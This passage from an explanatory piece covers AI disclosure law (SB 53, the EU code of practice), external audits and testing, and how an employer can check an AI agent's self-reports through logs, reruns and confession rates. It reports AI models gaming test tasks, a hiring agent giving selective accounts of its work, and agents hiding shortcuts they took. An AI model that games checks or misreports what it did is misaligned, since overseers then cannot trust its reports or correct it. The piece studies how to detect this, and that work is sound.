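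California and the European Union both limit what developers can leave out. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. "Misleading" could cover a true but selective account, as it does in Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, so it would not cover a selective account of how the hiring agent treats applicants.

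The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of those models. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to manage the risks.

Both sets of rules let developers withhold sensitive material. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This helps meet Milgrom's condition for healthy scepticism, because readers can see that something is missing. Neither set of rules prescribes a full list of tests, so a developer still has considerable freedom to choose its own tests and thresholds, rather like the provider who designed the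 lenient test.

Outside groups can check developers' disclosures for gaps. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers, scores Google's disclosures item by item. It awards a point, for example, for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how websites can opt out. A checklist can show that an item is missing, but it is less suited to finding true items that mislead. It also can't show why an item is missing. The developer may not have run the test, may consider the result a security risk, or may want to hide it.

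Outside testing is a stronger check than a developer's own testing because someone else chooses the questions. Google includes sections on independent external testing in its chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Gray Swan's tests allow comparison between companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Separate reports from the two companies could hardly establish such a difference, since each company could choose its own scenarios and definition of cheating.

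An outside evaluator may still depend on the developer for information. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, welcomes the report but regrets that Anthropic redacted some of it. Readers can't judge whether the redactions were justified.

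### Checking a self-report

Logs are the most direct check on what an agent did, provided that someone other than the agent records them. The employer could compare the hiring agent's report with a log of the pages it opened. Checking a random sample of a few dozen applications would probably reveal a common fault, as in an audit for cherry-picking. Many customers don't receive full logs, though, and a summary of the logs is itself a selective explanation.

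Reruns are better for claims about results. If an agent reports the best of ten runs of a useless method, the 1.5-point improvement will on average disappear when someone runs the method again. To check a trace, the employer could remove the gap from an applicant's CV and see whether the recommendation changes. If outputs vary by chance, the employer would need to repeat the comparison.

A confession needs less checking than a denial, because an agent usually has little to gain from inventing a fault. A denial is more credible the more often the agent confesses when it has done something wrong. Suppose an agent cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks, confesses to 40 of these, and wrongly confesses on 10 others. It cheats on 10 of the 950 tasks without a confession, so the absence of a confession lowers the estimated risk of cheating from 5% to about 1%.

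If an update makes the agent confess to only 10 of the 50 shortcuts, the chance that it took a shortcut when it confessed to nothing rises to about 4%. But the total number of confessions, including false ones, falls from 50 to 20, which looks like an improvement. Google's training run produced the same kind of false signal when mentions of hacking declined. The employer could guard against this by regularly giving the agent test tasks with an easy way to cheat, logging what it does, and counting how many of its shortcuts it admits.
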